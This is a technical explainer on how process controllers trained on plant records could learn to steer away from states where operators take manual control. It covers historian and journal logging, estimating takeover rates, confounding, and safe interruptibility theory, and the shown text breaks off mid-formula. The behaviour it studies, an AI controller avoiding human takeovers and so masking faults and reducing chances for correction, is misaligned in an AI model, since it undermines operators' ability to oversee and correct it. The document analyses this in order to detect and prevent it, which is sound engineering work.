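# Learned avoidance of operator takeover in process controllers trained on plant data

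## Process controllers, operators and what avoiding a takeover means

A process controller is software that sets the valves, pumps, heaters or setpoints (target values) of a continuously running plant, such as a refinery, a chemical works, a water works or the cooling plant of a large building. Operators monitor it from a control room and can take over by replacing its output with a manual one, for a single valve or for the whole controller. They take over more often in some plant states than in others. If the controller learns from the plant's records, or keeps learning while it runs the plant, these takeovers are part of its training data. It may learn to avoid the states where takeovers are common, drift into those states because operators have always rescued the plant there, or learn nothing from the takeovers.

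Learned avoidance of operator takeover is still a prediction for industrial plants. Theorists have proved results about learners that people interrupt, and experimenters have produced avoidance in toy environments, but no published work appears to have measured it in a process controller at a plant.

### The control room

The basic unit of control is the feedback loop. One example is the level control on a distillation column, a tall vessel that separates a mixture by boiling it, with the lighter component leaving at the top and the heavier one at the bottom. A sensor measures the liquid level in the drum at the top, and a controller compares the reading with a setpoint and opens or closes a valve slightly to reduce the difference, called the error. Most such loops use a PID rule, which responds to the size of the error, its accumulation over time and its rate of change. These loops together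 form the regulatory layer.

A supervisory layer sits above the regulatory layer and adjusts its setpoints, while the regulatory loops move the valves. *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (Rosenthal, 2026) simulates this arrangement on a standard 40-stage column. Every five minutes, the supervisor proposes purity setpoints for the top and bottom products, and the regulatory layer moves the actuators to reach them. The two purities are strongly coupled, so an operator who puts one purity loop into manual also changes the control problem for the other.

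Every control loop has an operating mode. In manual, the operator sets the valve position. In automatic, the controller moves the valve to hold a setpoint the operator has entered, and in cascade the setpoint comes from another controller. The automation supplier Valmet recommends the number of loops in their normal mode as a measure of a control system's health, since staff usually drop a loop to a lower mode when an instrument or valve fails. Switching modes can disturb the plant, so many controllers have setpoint tracking. According to the trade site instrumentation.co.za, this makes the setpoint follow the measurement while the loop is in manual, and someone has to restore the old setpoint at handback, when the controller takes over again.

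The trip system comes last. It is separate and automatic, has its own sensors, and shuts off the steam, or the whole plant, when pressure or temperature reaches a fixed limit. Operators try to act well before that. *Shadow operator* (2023) describes a training package for air separation plants in which the simulated controller has ten modes, nine of them faulty, and the trainee has to take control away from it before the safety alarm goes off. If operators in real plants are reasonably good at this, the plant's records will contain many takeovers and very few examples of what would have happened without them.

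Those records are stored in the historian, a database of measurements, setpoints, outputs and modes over time. It may or may not hold both the proposed action, which the controller computed, and the executed action, which reached the plant. An operator causes the difference between them during a takeover, but the two can also differ without human involvement. *OperAItor* (2026), a framework for running simulated chemical processes through faults, separates the requested intervention from the delivered one because a stuck or weakened actuator changes what reaches the plant.

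### Why operators take over

Operators sometimes take over in response to a real process upset. *Soft Sensors and Process Control using AI and Dynamic Simulation* (2022) describes an experiment on a methanol distillation plant that Mitsui Chemicals uses for training. Researchers sprayed the column with water to imitate heavy rain, and its temperature dropped at once. An operator who sees that in ordinary service has good reason to step in.

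Other takeovers involve faulty instruments. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) describes a dairy control room where a sensor on each milk container signals when the container needs cleaning. If the sensor is wrong and the operator presses the flush button, detergent runs into the remaining milk. An operator who knows about the fault calls maintenance instead of flushing, which in the data looks like ignoring a valid alert. Control Station, which sells loop-monitoring software, also lists sticky valves, poor tuning and lack of confidence in the equipment as causes of takeovers.

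According to the research that *Understanding Is Key* reviews, operators tend to work manually when they trust themselves more than the automation. In experiments with a simulated pasteurisation plant, participants turned to the automation when they could no longer manage conditions by hand, for instance during faults. That pattern would put many takeovers in manageable states and fewer in the worst ones, so takeovers would not become more frequent as danger rises. Real plants with long-serving crews may differ from the simulation.

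Operators can leave a loop in manual out of habit, long after the reason for taking over has gone. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* cites a proposal that they lean towards manual control but dislike switching in either direction. The magazine of AIChE, the American chemical engineers' institute, advises engineers looking for bad loops to start with those that run continuously in manual, because operators "quickly lose patience" with controllers that work badly. The automation society ISA repeats an estimate from before 2001 that 30 percent of loops run in manual. That figure may no longer hold, but older plant records will certainly contain long manual stretches that had little to do with the state of the process.

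The takeover rate is the probability per unit of time that an operator takes over from the controller in a given plant state. It depends on how hazardous the state is, but also on drifting analysers, maintenance schedules and the opinions of the operators on shift.

### Learning to run the column

Learned controllers are now ordinary products. Yokogawa announced on 17 November that AI functions, including AI control and AI estimation, had become a standard part of its CENTUM plant control system, with sales from 19 November (*「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売*, 2026). A chemical plant had already adopted Yokogawa's autonomous control AI, a reinforcement learning algorithm, for regular operation, according to Gas Processing News' *Yokogawa releases next generation of CENTUM VP integrated production control system* (2025). Honeywell (2026) introduced Experion Cognition on 9 June,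 after a live proof of concept at a petrochemical complex in Ruwais, Abu Dhabi, and planned to sell it from the third quarter. It makes recommendations and also automated decisions on the operator's behalf. In pilots, it predicted alarm incidents five to ten minutes ahead on average. Honeywell's release does not describe how the company trained it.

Reinforcement learning uses experience of actions and their results to find a rule for choosing actions. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) explains its vocabulary to process engineers, and the column can illustrate each term. The state $x$ is the condition of the column. Rosenthal's simulation describes it with 82 numbers, a composition and a liquid holdup for each of 41 stages, while a real controller receives only a few temperature, flow and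 level measurements and has to estimate the rest. The action $u$ is what the controller sets, here the two purity setpoints. The reward $r$ scores each step, for example as the value of the product sold minus the cost of steam and a penalty for impure product. (Bloor and colleagues minimise a cost instead, which is the reward with its sign reversed.) The policy is the rule that maps state to action.

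Value is the total future reward that the controller can expect from a state, with later rewards counting for less. A discount factor $\gamma$ just below 1 does this. With five-minute steps and $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward one hour ahead counts for 89 percent of its face amount and a reward one day ahead for about 6 percent. The value of taking an action in a state, usually written $Q$, obeys a simple recursion:

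$$Q(x,u) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r + \gamma V(x')\,\right]$$

Here $x'$ is the next state, $V(x')$ is its value and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over chance. The value of an action that leads to $x'$ therefore depends on what tends to happen after $x'$, including any tendency of operators to cut the feed.

In offline learning, the controller learns from a fixed historical record, such as three years of the column's historian data, while in online learning it learns as it runs the column. Learning can also be on-policy, which estimates the value of the behaviour actually followed, or off-policy, which estimates the value of a different behaviour from the same data. Suppose that at high feed the supervisor tightens the purity setpoint and, five minutes later, an operator takes over and cuts the steam. An on-policy learner estimates the value of tightening the setpoint from what happened next,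 including the steam cut. A common type of off-policy learner replaces the operator's action with the action it estimates to be best. The mixture of operator and older controller behaviour that produced the historical data is called the behaviour policy.

### Avoiding, relying on and ignoring takeovers

In an invented example, the column earns 8 units per five-minute step at moderate feed and 10 at high feed. Operators distrust an analyser that drifts at high feed, so they take over after an average of 20 steps at that rate. They then cut the feed, and the column earns 4 units per step until they hand control back.

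| What happens at high feed | Average reward per step |
|---|---|
| Nobody takes over, and the column runs normally | 10 |
| Takeover after 20 steps, lasting two hours | 6.7 |
| Takeover after 20 steps, lasting half an hour | 8.6 |
| Nobody takes over, the column floods after 20 steps, and restarting takes a day | 0.65 |

With two-hour takeovers in its records, a learner that uses the average without adjustment gets 6.7 at high feed and 8 at moderate feed, so it keeps the feed down. If the column would have run normally at high feed, this is takeover avoidance, which means steering away from a state because operators take over there, beyond what the physical hazard or lost production would justify. If the column would have flooded, keeping the feed down is hazard avoidance, which is correct, and a learner that modelled the flooding correctly would do the same.

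If the takeovers last only half an hour, the average rises to 8.6, so the learner chooses high feed. If the flooding is real, the learner has now learned to rely on takeovers, and the plant avoids flooding only while an attentive operator is at the desk.

The two middle figures are the same whether or not the column would have flooded, because the operator took over before anyone could find out. Separating hazard avoidance from takeover avoidance therefore requires a comparison that the data do not directly contain. Let $V_1$ be the value of a state with takeovers as operators practise them, and $V_0$ its value if operators never took over there. Hazard avoidance is a response to a low $V_0$, takeover avoidance to a $V_1$ below $V_0$, and reliance on takeovers to a $V_1$ above $V_0$.

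A learner that ignores takeovers acts on $V_0$. The corresponding property in the theory is safe interruptibility, which means that the learner ends up behaving as if it would never be interrupted again. If the estimate of $V_0$ is right, the learner makes the right choice for the column in both cases, high feed if the column is sound and moderate feed if it floods. The estimate has to come from physics, a simulator or the rare occasions when nobody stepped in. Ignoring takeovers also discards whatever the operators knew that the sensors did not record, as in the dairy.

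Rosenthal's simulation gives a rough indication of how poorly interventions can indicate danger. In it, a large language model proposes setpoints, and an automatic gate simulates each proposal 30 minutes ahead and blocks it if it would break a constraint. In one large set of runs, 534 of the gate's 590 interventions arose where the purity specification was exactly at a safety limit, which made even a well-behaved operating point unusable. The gate also corrected 318 actively harmful proposals, so its interventions did carry some information about danger, but a learner trained to minimise them would also have learned a good deal unrelated to danger. An operator's reasons for intervening are likely to be more mixed than a software gate's.

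### When avoidance does harm

Hazard avoidance is usually desirable in a plant. If a controller keeps the column away from flooding, it hardly matters whether the operators' past caution helped to teach it. Takeover avoidance in a harmless state reduces production, by 2 units out of 10 at every step in the example. That loss is easy to miss because the column runs smoothly.

It can also hide faults. Suppose the reflux valve, which returns liquid to the top of the column, sticks when it is more than 80 percent open, and operators have been taking over whenever it gets there. A controller that learns to keep the valve below 80 percent ends the takeovers. The loop now stays in its normal mode, so Valmet's health measure improves, and an engineer who follows AIChE's advice to look for loops in manual finds nothing. Operators may not discover that the valve still sticks until a rainstorm makes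 full reflux necessary.

Avoiding takeovers also reduces opportunities for correction. A takeover is one of the few times someone who knows the plant records a disagreement with the controller, and a controller that avoids takeovers produces fewer of these records, whether or not it has improved. Operators also lose practice. *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management* (2026) cites what Lisanne Bainbridge called the ironies of automation in 1983, that people still have to handle the novel and compound upsets, and must then intervene suddenly in a process whose parts all affect one another. Fewer takeovers are welcome when someone has fixed the cause by repairing the valve or retuning the loop, but the count alone cannot distinguish this from avoidance.

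### No operator in the model

A process controller can learn to avoid operator takeover even if its inputs are only temperatures, flows and levels, with no signal for the operating mode and no variable that represents a person. If the recorded rewards fall after the feed to a column passes a certain rate, the controller learns a lower value for operating in that region and holds the feed a few percent lower. The mode switch still works, but the column seldom reaches the condition in which an operator would use it.

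To a controller, an operator with steady habits can look the same as a piece of equipment. *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy* gives an example from the Tennessee Eastman process, a widely used simulation of a chemical plant. In 1996 N. L. Ricker built control loops for it that cut production as reactor pressure approaches the trip limit, and he described them as automated operator interventions for extreme conditions. A controller trained only on pressures and flows would get the same data from Ricker's loops as from a person who always cuts production at the same pressure.

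Operators are not always consistent about when they take over, and a controller can learn the patterns in their inconsistency. The dairy runs two twelve-hour shifts. If a plant's night crew took over more readily than its day crew, a controller with a clock among its inputs could learn to run cautiously at night. Outdoor temperature might work nearly as well as a clock. The controller's code and list of inputs would not reveal this behavior, so an engineer looking for it has to know when and where the takeovers happened.

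## Finding takeovers in plant logs and estimating where they happen

Engineers usually have to assemble a list of takeovers from the historian, the alarm and event journal, and the operators' written shift log. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, observe that plants log manual interventions but rarely analyse them, and that the way they are recorded can make analysis hard.

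### The historian

The historian usually keeps each loop's measurement, setpoint, output and mode as separate tags, or named time series. A change of mode from automatic or cascade to manual marks a possible takeover. During a takeover, the output tag holds the operator's value, and often no tag holds the controller's proposed action. If the loop uses setpoint tracking, the setpoint follows the measurement while the operator is in charge, so the recorded error is close to zero and the takeover looks like excellent control.

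Historians also discard data to save space. According to its supplier AVEVA, the widely used PI historian keeps only the points needed to redraw a signal and fills in the rest by interpolation. The usual method, called swinging door compression, checks whether a straight line still fits every reading since the last stored point to within a set tolerance. When no line fits, the historian stores the previous reading and starts again from there.

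Thornhill, Choudhury and Shah (2004), in *The impact of compression on data-driven process analyses*, found that compression alters both the mean and the variance of a signal. They advise against analysing data that a historian has compressed by more than a factor of three. In one set of 21 tags from a Celanese plant, only five met that standard, and the worst had a factor of 94. Their test for compression is easy to run. A signal reconstructed from compressed data consists of straight segments, so its second differences are zero except at the joints, which an engineer can count. One tag had 1,500 samples and only 36 segments, a factor of about 42. More recently, Faqehi, Alhuraib and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Data Compression in Real-Time and Historical Data Acquisition Systems*, reported that overly aggressive compression loses 35 percent of short-lived anomalies, which may include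 the ones that made the operator act.

Setpoints and limits tolerate more compression because they stay constant for long periods, and the same should be true of modes. But the engineer has to read a mode tag as a series of steps, because interpolating between automatic (1) and manual (0) produces a mode of 0.5, which does not exist.

Interpolation can also make an effect appear to come before its cause. The trade magazine Control Global describes a team that spent most of a day studying flows and temperatures that seemed to ramp just before a compressor upset. The historian had sampled every 10 seconds and drawn lines between the readings, and the ramps vanished when the team looked only at the stored readings. Hourly averages are worse, because a ten-minute takeover becomes an hour that was 83 percent automatic, and the hour's average pressure mixes the pressure that alarmed the operator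 with the pressure after the correction.

### The event journal and the shift log

The journal holds time-stamped events. According to the trade magazine Oilfield Technology, a modern control system records manual output changes, mode changes, setpoint adjustments, alarm acknowledgements, suppressed alarms and bypasses there. The audit trail, the part that covers operators' own entries, can show whether a person or a program changed a mode, which the historian's mode tag generally cannot.

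Raw journals can have missing records, inconsistent time formats and wrong descriptions, as Hu, Al-Dabbagh and colleagues (2018) note in *Extraction and Graphical Representation of Operator Responses to Multivariate Alarms*. The journal and historian clocks may also differ. According to Control Global, a historian's time stamp can come from the control system, from the server that passes the data on or from the historian itself, and the analyst may not know which. A 30-second error can place an operator's correction before the takeover it belongs to. Mode changes appear in both the journal and the historian, so the engineer can match them, measure the typical offset and check whether it drifts over the year.

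Of these records, only the shift log is likely to include the reason for a takeover. *Human-system Interface Style Guide for ACORN Control System* (2026), based on interviews with operators of a particle accelerator, reports that they rely heavily on their electronic log for troubleshooting and for the history of unusual events. That log is a separate application from the control system, so connecting an entry to a mode change requires comparing timestamps and reading the entries.

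The research plant described in *Batch Distillation Data for Developing Machine Learning Anomaly Detection Methods* (2025) keeps better-organized records than most production plants are likely to have for past years. Its control system stores all sensor readings every second and writes actuator changes and exceeded safety thresholds to a time-stamped file. An electronic journal links equipment changes and known anomalies to each run.

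### What counts as a takeover

For counting purposes, a takeover begins when an operator replaces the output of a controller that has been in charge for at least ten minutes, and ends when the operator hands control back. The replacement must happen outside any planned procedure and before any automatic trip. The ten-minute minimum is a choice, and a slow column may need a longer one. For each takeover, the engineer should record the start and end times, whether it covered one loop or the whole controller, the plant state shortly before it started, and any reason given in the shift log.

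The meaning of "output" depends on which controller the engineer is studying. A supervisory controller's output is a setpoint, so an operator who types a different setpoint into one of its loops has taken over from it, even though that loop never entered manual. The mode tag shows this takeover as a change from cascade to automatic, so a search for "manual" would miss it.

Several other events leave similar traces.

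| Event | Typical trace in the logs | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Planned manual period | Manual mode around a start-up, grade change or equipment swap | Leave out the event and its hours |
| Setpoint nudge | New target for a loop whose setpoint the operator always enters, mode unchanged | Keep the hours, count no takeover |
| Clamped limits | Normal mode, but output stuck between narrow limits | Count separately and leave out the hours |
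| Controller or instrument fault | Fault flag, then a mode change with no operator entry | Leave out the event and the hours until handback |
| Automatic trip | Interlock entry, then a mode change | Count as a process hazard |

Planned periods of manual control are the hardest to separate from takeovers. AIChE notes that operators at ethylene plants commonly put loops in manual while swapping cracking heaters or switching dryers. It also lists manual operation during large disturbances, which is a takeover. Both may leave identical traces, so the engineer needs the maintenance schedule or the shift log to distinguish them.

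Clamped limits are easy to overlook because the controller's mode tag still reads "on", and they may be common. In *Increasing Customer Value of Industrial Control Performance Monitoring*, Desborough and Miller (2002) drew on their experience at Honeywell with model predictive controllers, which use a model of the plant to plan several moves ahead. They reported that as many as 30 percent were out of service, and that operators had made a similar number ineffective by narrowing the limits until the controller could hardly move anything.

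Faults and trips are easier to distinguish from takeovers because the order of log entries identifies them. *Enhancing failure prediction in nuclear industry* (2025) describes equipment whose automation system sets a fault flag to 1 and takes the equipment offline until a technician intervenes. In *OperAItor*'s simulated plant, a worsening upset first raises an alarm, then activates an interlock (an automatic protective action) and finally stops the plant. If an operator switches to manual after the alarm but before the interlock, that is a takeover, whereas a mode change after the interlock is part of the trip. Acknowledging the alarm doesn't count as a takeover because it doesn't affect the process.

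The last decision is when to count two actions as part of the same takeover. In *Towards Operator 4.0, Increasing Production Efficiency and Reducing Operator Workload*, Dörgő, Varga and colleagues (2018) grouped operator actions from the journal of a coker, a unit that cracks heavy oil residue, at the Danube Refinery in Hungary. They treated actions within ten seconds of each other as one response, and started a new episode after 240 seconds without any operator action. Process engineers at the refinery helped choose the longer window. It is probably too short for takeovers, because an operator who tries automatic for five minutes, dislikes the result and returns to manual has arguably made only one. No window is clearly right, so it is worth repeating the count with the window halved and doubled.

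### How often operators intervene

Published counts of takeovers vary widely, partly because they measure different things. Yokogawa's *Enhancing Automation Performance Reduces Operator Stress* reports on distillation columns at ISP Marl, a German chemical producer. In spring 2013, each operator there switched loops between automatic and manual about 65 times a day. Comparable plants averaged about 40, and the best quarter of plants had 10 or fewer. A handful of tags accounted for between a quarter and a third of all interventions, so a plant-wide count of takeovers may mostly reflect a few bad loops.

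Dörgő and colleagues extracted almost 10,000 series of operator actions from about four months of the coker's journal, or roughly 80 a day. These include every kind of adjustment, and in some the operator pressed the same button repeatedly to raise a value in steps. Because the researchers were looking for habitual responses, they kept only the stretches that contained operator actions. This removed the periods without operator actions, which are needed to calculate a takeover rate.

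The published method closest to what a controller's designer needs comes from the automation supplier ABB. In *Workflow mining of operator audit trails*, Schmidt, Gärtler and colleagues used six months of data from a medium-sized power plant that stores 8,000 signals and generates about 80 million events a year. Their tool starts from an operator's entry and collects other entries close to it in time. It then compares moving averages of the signals just before the intervention with their long-term normal values, and treats signals that differ by more than a threshold as candidate causes. The aim was to write step-by-step guidance for operators, such as how to handle a waste incinerator's burner. In this study, the team examined only signals that belonged to the intervention itself, so the method could miss a cause elsewhere in the plant.

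Hu and colleagues looked for regular sequences in a journal of 13,917 events of 134 kinds. If $|A>B|$ is the number of times that event $B$ comes directly after event $A$, their measure of dependency is

$$\frac{|A>B| - |B>A|}{|A>B| + |B>A| + 1}$$

They kept pairs that scored at least 0.9, which requires at least nine occurrences in one order and none in the other. The measure captures the order of events, from which cause can only be inferred. Two of their findings call for caution in identifying takeovers from alarms. In one sequence, operators opened a valve to clear a low alarm, but the two more severe alarms on the same variable cleared because an operator had changed the alarm limits. In another, closing a valve set off the alarm and an operator then reopened the valve, so operators sometimes cause the condition that precedes an intervention.

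Surveys of loops in manual provide a different measure. In 2002, Desborough and Miller reported on 26,000 PID loops across the process industries and classed 36 percent as "open loop", meaning that the loop was in manual, or its output stuck at a limit, for more than 30 percent of the data. A 2020 article in ISA's magazine reported much lower figures from 116 plants, where 14 percent of loops spent most of their time outside their normal mode and another 5 percent did so occasionally. Its author is president of Control Station, and the plants were customers that had bought its software for finding such loops, so the average plant may have a larger share of them. The two surveys also used different definitions. The share has probably fallen since 2002, but it is uncertain by how much.

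An engineer can use these percentages to estimate how many hours of data to discard. They are a poor guide to how often takeovers happen, because a loop that spent all year in manual had no takeovers that year, and a loop that operators switch many times a day can still spend most of its time in automatic.

The ISA article also asserts, without giving numbers, that operators tend to move critical loops to manual near a constraint or when the production rate changes greatly. If it is right, takeovers concentrate near danger more than the pasteurisation experiments suggested. An engineer can check this for a particular plant by estimating the takeover rate in each state.

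### Estimating the takeover rate

The simplest estimate for a plant state $x$ divides the number of takeovers that began there, $N(x)$, by the hours the controller was in charge there, $T(x)$:

$$\hat{\lambda}(x) = \frac{N(x)}{T(x)}$$

Here is an invented record for a distillation column.

| Column pressure | Hours under automatic control | Takeovers | Takeovers per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 200 | 40 | 0.20 |
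| Normal | 1,200 | 12 | 0.01 |
| All | 1,400 | 52 | 0.037 |

High pressure is a takeover-prone state, with a rate of 0.20 takeovers per hour against an average of 0.037. The expected time before an operator steps in is about 5 hours at high pressure and about 100 hours at normal pressure. If the takeover rate is $\lambda$, the probability of a takeover during a short step of length $\Delta$ is $1 - e^{-\lambda\Delta}$. For a five-minute step, this is 1.7 percent at high pressure and 0.08 percent at normal pressure.

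If takeovers occurred independently, the 95 percent confidence intervals would be 0.14 to 0.27 at high pressure and 0.005 to 0.017 at normal pressure. The true uncertainty is larger because takeovers come in clusters. One faulty valve, for example, can cause several in a night. Resampling whole weeks rather than single hours gives intervals that better reflect this uncertainty.

The denominator of the takeover rate should include only hours under automatic control, because an operator cannot take over from a controller that is already in manual. Suppose there were 40 takeovers at high pressure in 200 hours of automatic control, and each lasted five hours. The correct rate is 0.20 per hour, but including the 200 manual hours would halve it to 0.10. The error is largest in the states where operators stay in control longest, which may well be the states that worry them most.

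In the extreme case, operators always switch to manual before the column reaches a certain pressure. The log might then show 300 hours at that pressure, all in manual, and no takeovers. Dividing takeovers by total hours gives a rate of zero, which makes that pressure look like the safest state in the plant. But the takeover rate is unknown, because the controller never ran at that pressure.

The timing of the state reading also matters. An operator who takes over at high pressure will usually bring the pressure down, so a reading taken a few minutes late puts the takeover in the wrong row. If that happened to 6 of the 40 takeovers, the rate at normal pressure would rise by half, from 0.010 to 0.015. Stored readings from a few minutes before the operator acted are safer.

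Pressure alone describes a column crudely, but ten variables with three bands each would make 59,049 states, far too many to estimate from 1,400 hours of data. The usual solution is to cut the record into short steps, mark the steps in which a takeover began, and fit a logistic regression, which estimates how each variable changes the odds of a takeover. A common rule of thumb is to have ten events per variable, so 52 takeovers are enough for about five variables.

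The regression should include the variables that operators respond to. At Marl, the performance of the air-cooled condensers varied with the weather, so outdoor temperature would be a strong candidate. Controller tuning is another. Desborough and Miller describe a typical case in which a night operator changes a controller's gain, which sets how strongly it reacts, to suit maximum production. The day operator, who hasn't heard about the change and is trying to save energy, gets repeated alarms and puts the controller in manual. A regression on process measurements alone would attribute the takeover to the energy-saving condition and miss the gain change, which is recorded in the journal.

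### Which controller the operators were correcting

A takeover rate describes how operators behave towards a particular controller, so what we can learn from a record depends on who or what was running the plant at the time.

Some plant logs record fully manual operation. Durkin, Stolte and Mercangöz (2025), whose *HOFLON* method learns start-ups and changes of product grade from plant logs, note that plants have long relied on a handful of expert operators for these tasks. Manual logs show how these operators run the plant, but they can't be used to estimate a takeover rate, because they contain no hours under automatic control and therefore no takeovers.

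Most continuous operation runs under conventional automation, with operators taking over at times. The takeover rate depends on both the plant state and the behaviour of the PID loops or predictive controller in use at the time. At Marl, engineers retuned the loops after the 2013 study and added a ramp function for start-up. By October 2014, the columns usually recovered from weather upsets without operator help. A controller trained on the spring 2013 log would therefore learn how often operators corrected the loops before they were retuned.

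A plant may also have records of an earlier learned controller, which seem the closest match for its successor but have two problems. Operators may have watched the earlier controller more closely than they watch familiar equipment. It may also have avoided states where takeovers are likely, leaving few hours from which to estimate a rate there. For example, ten automatic hours at high pressure without a takeover are compatible with any rate up to about 0.3 per hour, including the 0.20 in the table.

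With either kind of automation, the log shows how operators responded to an earlier controller. The controller now in training may move valves more gently and worry operators less, or make moves they can't follow and worry them more, so its own takeover rate is unknown until it runs.

Many historical records mix data from several sources. Chan, Evripidou and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Hybrid Offline Reinforcement Learning with Online Action Selection*, assume that their data may come from different operators or from controllers with different tunings, and that the source of each part is unknown. Their test data consist of 100 simulated reactor start-ups under conventional control with randomly chosen tunings. The total reward averaged 10,414 but fell as low as 5,752, so the same reactor can appear to run well or badly depending on the tuning. In a real plant, the engineer can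 often use the journal's configuration entries to label each stretch of data with the controller and tuning in use. It is better to estimate takeover rates separately for each controller and tuning, and to pool them only if they agree.

### Reasons that no tag records

Even a perfect log of actions would leave out much of what operators know, such as a smell of solvent or news that a bearing is due for replacement. In their patent *Method for identifying a sequence of events associated with a condition* (2019), Gugaliya, Bhutani and colleagues at ABB point out that control room operators talk constantly with field technicians and management, and that plants do not record these conversations. In one of their examples, an operator at a cement plant calls a power plant to ask for another 10 MW. The power plant's log would show a setpoint change with no visible cause. Hu and colleagues likewise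 exclude talking to colleagues, consulting notes and thinking about causes, because control systems usually cannot store them.

The same logged state can therefore cover different situations. Suppose that during 50 of the 200 high-pressure hours in the table, operators had heard that a condenser fan was failing. They took over 35 times in those hours and 5 times in the other 150. The takeover rate was then 0.70 per hour with the failing fan and 0.03 without it, so the estimate of 0.20 is too low for the first group of hours and too high for the second. A controller whose only input is pressure cannot distinguish them.

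Statisticians call the news about the fan an unobserved confounder: something missing from the data that influences both the action and its outcome. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) expresses the problem in terms of probabilities. If $x$ is the logged state, $a$ the operator's action and $u$ the missing information, then in general

$$p(u \mid x, a) \neq p(u \mid x)$$

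In the example, the fan was failing in 25 percent of the high-pressure hours but in 35 of the 40 takeovers (88 percent). The outcomes that follow takeovers therefore come mostly from hours with a failing fan, which can bias the value a learner assigns to high pressure or to the operator's action.

This is a common weakness of learning from records. According to *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals* (2023), offline methods almost universally require that the data include everything the past decision-maker used. *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (2026) considers data from agents with better sensors than the learner has. Plant operators similarly have information that a process controller lacks, such as radio reports and smells.

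Simulator studies avoid part of the difficulty because the researchers choose the fault and know when it begins, whereas a plant log usually records when the operator switched to manual but not when the trouble began. Amazu and colleagues had 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, run a simulated formaldehyde plant. Each fault began 60 seconds into the run, and the researchers measured how long participants took to switch the affected equipment from automatic to manual. Filtering out less important alarms made no significant difference to that time in any of three scenarios. In a related experiment with 47 participants, Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, used process and interface logs to predict with 95.8 percent accuracy whether a participant would handle an upset successfully. Logs evidently contain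 a lot of information about how an intervention is going, but neither experiment shows that they can be used to work out why an operator in a working plant decided to intervene.

The engineer can partly check whether the log omits reasons for takeovers by testing whether a takeover on the previous shift makes another more likely when the logged state is the same. *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration* proves that, under some technical conditions, if the logged state contains everything from the past that matters for the future, then any hidden influence on actions must be memoryless, with no direct carry-over from one step to the next. A failing fan is not memoryless, because it keeps failing until someone repairs it. If one takeover does make another more likely, the log is missing something that persists, such as a fault or a cautious crew, and the shift log for those days is the first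 place to look. Finding no such link is weaker evidence, because a single phone call can prompt a takeover without leaving a pattern.

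## Recording a takeover as an action or as plant behaviour

After listing the takeovers, an engineer decides whether to attribute what followed each one, in the training data, to the operator's action or to the controller's proposal. This choice can determine whether the controller learns to avoid takeovers.

In an invented example, a controller starts each shift either cautiously or aggressively. A cautious shift yields 100 units of profit. Halfway through an aggressive shift, the controller can either hold its course, which brings the shift's total profit to 110, or back down, which brings it to 80. It always proposes to hold, but in 40 percent of aggressive shifts the operators take over and force it to back down.

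Q-learning, a common off-policy method, values a choice by assuming that the best available action follows it. If the record stores executed actions, some shifts in it start aggressively and hold, earning 110, while others start aggressively and back down, earning 80. Because holding earns more, Q-learning values an aggressive start at 110 and ranks it above a cautious one, and the takeovers don't affect this value.

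Sarsa (state, action, reward, state, action) is an on-policy method that uses the action the plant actually received next, so it values an aggressive start at 0.6 × 110 + 0.4 × 80 = 98 and chooses caution.

Suppose the engineer now stores proposed actions and runs Q-learning again. The proposed action in every aggressive shift is to hold, which earns 110 in 60 percent of cases and 80 in the rest. The data don't show the operator's part in this, so the column seems to lose 30 units at random. Proposing to hold is worth 98 on average, and Q-learning also chooses caution. The shifts and the algorithm are unchanged, but the takeover now looks like plant behaviour.

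Whether 110 is the right value depends on why the operators stepped in. If they did so out of habit, an aggressive shift would have yielded 110 without them. If they stepped in because the column was about to flood, and holding would have yielded only 20 in those shifts, the true value without takeovers is 0.6 × 110 + 0.4 × 20 = 74. Q-learning on executed actions would still give 110, because the record contains examples of holding only from shifts where it went well. This is the same confounding as with the failing condenser fan.

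### Interruption as a policy imposed on the learner

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) begins with a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. If the robot learns from these interruptions as though they were part of its task, it has more incentive to stay indoors than its designers intended.

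Their solution is to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the learner's own policy. An interruption has three elements. The function $I(x)$ gives the probability, between 0 and 1, that state $x$ calls for an interruption, for instance because someone has pressed a button. The interruption policy $\pi^{\mathrm{INT}}$ then chooses the actions, such as backing down. The number $\theta_t$, also between 0 and 1, limits how often the learner obeys at time $t$. Together they turn an ordinary policy $\pi$ into an interruptible one:

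$$\mathrm{INT}^{\theta}(\pi)(u \mid x) = \theta_t I(x)\,\pi^{\mathrm{INT}}(u \mid x) + \bigl(1-\theta_t I(x)\bigr)\,\pi(u \mid x)$$

The button press is an event in the world, but the learner's behaviour includes following the interruption policy afterwards. Storing executed actions treats a takeover in the same way, because it records the operator's valve position as an action the learner took.

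These elements allow a precise definition of safe interruptibility, the property of ending up behaving as if no interruption will ever come again. Let $h_t$ be everything that has happened up to time $t$, including interruptions. Let $V^{\pi}(h_t)$ be the value of continuing from there with the learner's own policy and no further interruptions, and $V^{*}(h_t)$ the value of continuing with the best possible policy, also uninterrupted. Then, for every choice of $I$ and $\pi^{\mathrm{INT}}$, there must be some sequence $\theta_t$ rising to 1 for which, with probability 1,

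$$\lim_{t \to \infty} \left[ V^{*}(h_t) - V^{\pi}(h_t) \right] = 0$$

A weaker version requires only that the average of this difference over time goes to zero. Neither version concerns how much the plant earns while operators are still interrupting. A controller could satisfy the definition even if it proposed the same action every day and operators overrode it every time.

Orseau and Armstrong compare two standard learning rules. Q-learning updates its estimate after each step by

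$$Q(x,u) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(x,u) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{u'} Q(x',u')\right]$$

where the learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far one new experience moves the estimate. Sarsa replaces the maximum with the value of the next executed action, $u'_{\mathrm{exec}}$:

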